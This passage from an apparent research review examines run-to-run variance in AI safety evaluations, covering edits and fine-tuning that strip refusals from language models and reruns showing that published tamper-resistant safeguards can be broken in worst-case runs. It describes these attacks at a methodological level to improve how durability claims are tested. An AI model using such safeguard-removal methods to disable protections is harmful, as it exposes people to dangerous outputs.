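The repeated runs are also evidence against dismissing all single-run results. Young calculated how much of the variation in the small models' refusal rates came from the method and how much from the seed. With five methods and two seeds, the method accounted for 94% of the variance on one model (p = 0.003) and 88% on the other (p = 0.015).

These shares are somewhat too high because two-run averages differ partly by chance. Even if all five methods were the same, the expected share would be 4/9, or 44%. A standard correction reduces the two shares to about 88% and 77%, so the choice of method still has a large effect.

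The rankings were steadier because the gaps between methods were large. With the first seed, refusal rates on one of the small models ranged from under 5% to over 50%, depending on the method. A 9 pp shift barely affects a comparison between methods at opposite ends of that range but can easily reverse the order of two methods 5 pp apart. A single-run table may therefore separate the extremes correctly while its middle ranks are mostly noise. The differences between releases were often no larger than the noise, so a second seed changed them much more.

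### Studies with smaller spreads

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary later training restores the refusals that an edit has removed. They repeated one condition five times, and the models refused 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16 of 100 prompts. The standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, about an eighth of Young's.

A likely reason for the gap is that all five repeats began with the same edited model. Glass and colleagues repeated only the later training, while Young repeated the search that produced the edit. The low refusal rate doesn't explain the gap, because Young's second model predicts a standard deviation of 10.3 pp at 14.6%, the average of the five repeats. The small number of repeats doesn't explain it either, because the 95% interval for the 1.1 pp standard deviation extends only to about 3.3 pp.

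Their figure may not apply to the rest of their study, because they repeated only the kind of later training that hardly changed the refusal rate. The other kind, which they ran once on each model, raised the rate by 41 to 74 pp. Those increases are so large that the finding would hold even with a standard deviation of 9 pp. Smaller differences between the five models in how far refusals recovered are less certain.

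Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied accidental loss of refusals. They fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks in sequence, with and without measures to preserve safety, then measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests. The standard deviation of that rate across three seeds was between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points in every condition.

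Changing the order of the tasks had a much larger effect than changing the seed. For one model trained without protective measures, the standard deviation was 2.5 pp across seeds and 16.8 pp across three task orders. Across all six possible orders, its final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. A seed sweep at one task order would have given a precise estimate for that order but shown little about the others.

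| Study | Repeated | Held fixed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | The search for an edit | Released model | 9.2 pp |
| Glass and colleagues | Later training | Edited model | 1.1 pp |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Fine-tuning, with new seeds | Released model and task order | 0.5 to 2.5 pp |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Fine-tuning, with new task orders | Released model and seed | Up to 16.8 pp |

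The studies also differ in their models, prompts and judges, so the table can't isolate the effect of what the researchers repeated. But it does show why using a spread from another study is risky. With a spread of 1.1 pp instead of 9.2 pp, Young's threshold would fall from 25.9 to 3.1 pp, and most of the 16 differences would exceed it.

Text sampling can add to the spread. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data with five seeds each and sampled their answers at random. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. For five runs drawn from a bell curve, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04.

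A test with too few prompts can also produce a large spread by itself. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one defence ended with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a gap of only two responses on a ten-prompt test. The standard deviation is 14 pp, about what chance would produce on ten prompts if both models were equally likely to refuse. The paper lists a larger test set and averaging over seeds as the first improvements to make.

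None of these repeats retrained the released model, so they provide no estimate of how much the results would vary if it were retrained. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier research had compared how refusal works within one training run or between different kinds of model, but never between training runs that used the same data recipe.

### When the most damaging run matters

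In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran published tests of two safeguards. The developers had reported that both safeguards withstood further training meant to undo them. Qi and colleagues used the developers' released models and code, and ran each test five times with different seeds.

The developers of the first safeguard tested it with a fixed data order and no random sampling. Repeating that test gives the same result every time, which can look like strong evidence of reliability. When Qi and colleagues varied the data order, the published results fell within the range of the new ones. But in two configurations, the most damaging of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

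The second safeguard was meant to remove hazardous knowledge, which was measured with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The developers had reported that two of three attempts to restore the knowledge failed completely and one partly succeeded. The published scores were again within the range of the reruns. But for each attempt, the best of five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard.

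The developers' figures were accurate, but their claims of durability did not hold. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case claims from worst-case claims. An average-case claim concerns what usually happens, such as whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident. A worst-case claim is that no attacker of a stated kind can remove the safeguard. One successful run refutes a worst-case claim, no matter how many other runs fail, because an attacker needs only one success.

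A confidence interval for the mean does not show how low a single run can score. Suppose a method's models refuse 60% of harmful prompts on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. Ten runs typically give a 95% interval of about 53% to 67% for the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten will average about 46%, and the lowest of a hundred about 37%. More runs narrow the interval but tend to lower the worst score. The bootstrap does not work for minimums, so it cannot give a reliable interval for the worst score either.

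The formula for best-of-many responses also applies to runs if each run either breaks the safeguard or doesn't. If each run breaks it with probability q, an attacker who makes k independent runs succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A defender who sees no break in n independent runs can be 95% confident only that q is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a break | Highest plausible chance of a break per run | Highest plausible chance of a break in ten runs |
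|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Ten runs without a successful attack are very weak evidence that a safeguard would withstand an attacker who can also make ten attempts. Even 299 such runs cover only the kind of attack tested, and Qi and colleagues found that other small changes to the tests could also defeat the safeguards. They recommend limiting claims to a stated threat, and compare this to the ratings of household safes, some of which are certified to resist common tools for 15 minutes. Researchers who claim a safeguard is durable could likewise report the class of attack, the number of runs and the worst result.

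Choosing the worst of several runs can exaggerate the damage, so researchers should test that model again on new prompts. If it still refuses few of them, the safeguard has failed for that model, and researchers don't need more training runs to show this. Average results still matter for other purposes. Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard that sometimes fails may still make attacks harder or reduce accidental damage.

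### How many runs each claim needs

With σ at 9.2 pp, the power formula gives the number of runs per method needed to detect a 10 pp difference in average refusal rates with 80% power:

2 × 9.2² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 10² = 13.3, or 14 runs.

The small-sample correction raises this to 15 runs. The formula gives 7 runs if σ is 6.4 pp and 41 if it is 16.1 pp, the two ends of its interval. With σ at 9.2 pp, detecting a 5 pp difference would take about 53 runs.

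One run per condition is far too few to detect a 10 pp difference reliably. If two conditions truly differ by that much, single runs will differ by more than Young's 25.9 pp threshold only about 11% of the time, and when they do, the observed gap will be at least two and a half times the true one. The true difference would have to be about 37 pp for an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Fourteen runs for each of the 32 main conditions would mean 448 searches. Young recommends at least two seeds per model and method, and leaves a second run of the main conditions to future work. Two runs per condition would be too few to detect a 10 pp difference, but they would let researchers measure the spread directly instead of borrowing an estimate from elsewhere. With 32 pairs of runs, the 95% interval for σ would be about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times now. Researchers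 could then use further runs for the few comparisons that matter most.

The table shows what conclusions different numbers of runs can support when two methods share a starting model and a prompt list. The figures assume a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points (pp). If the standard deviation were 2.5 pp, three runs per method would be enough to detect a 10 pp difference.

| Runs per method | Claims the runs can support | Claims they can't support | Typical 95% margin for a difference in means |
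|---|---|---|---|
| One | How this particular model behaves, or that a safeguard can fail | The method's average, the order of similar methods, or durability | None can be calculated |
| Three | A difference in averages of about 28 pp or more | That two methods are equal, or that failures are rare | ±21 pp |
| Ten or more | A difference of about 12 pp or more, and a usable estimate of the spread | That no run will break a safeguard, or that the result holds for other starting models | ±9 pp with ten runs |
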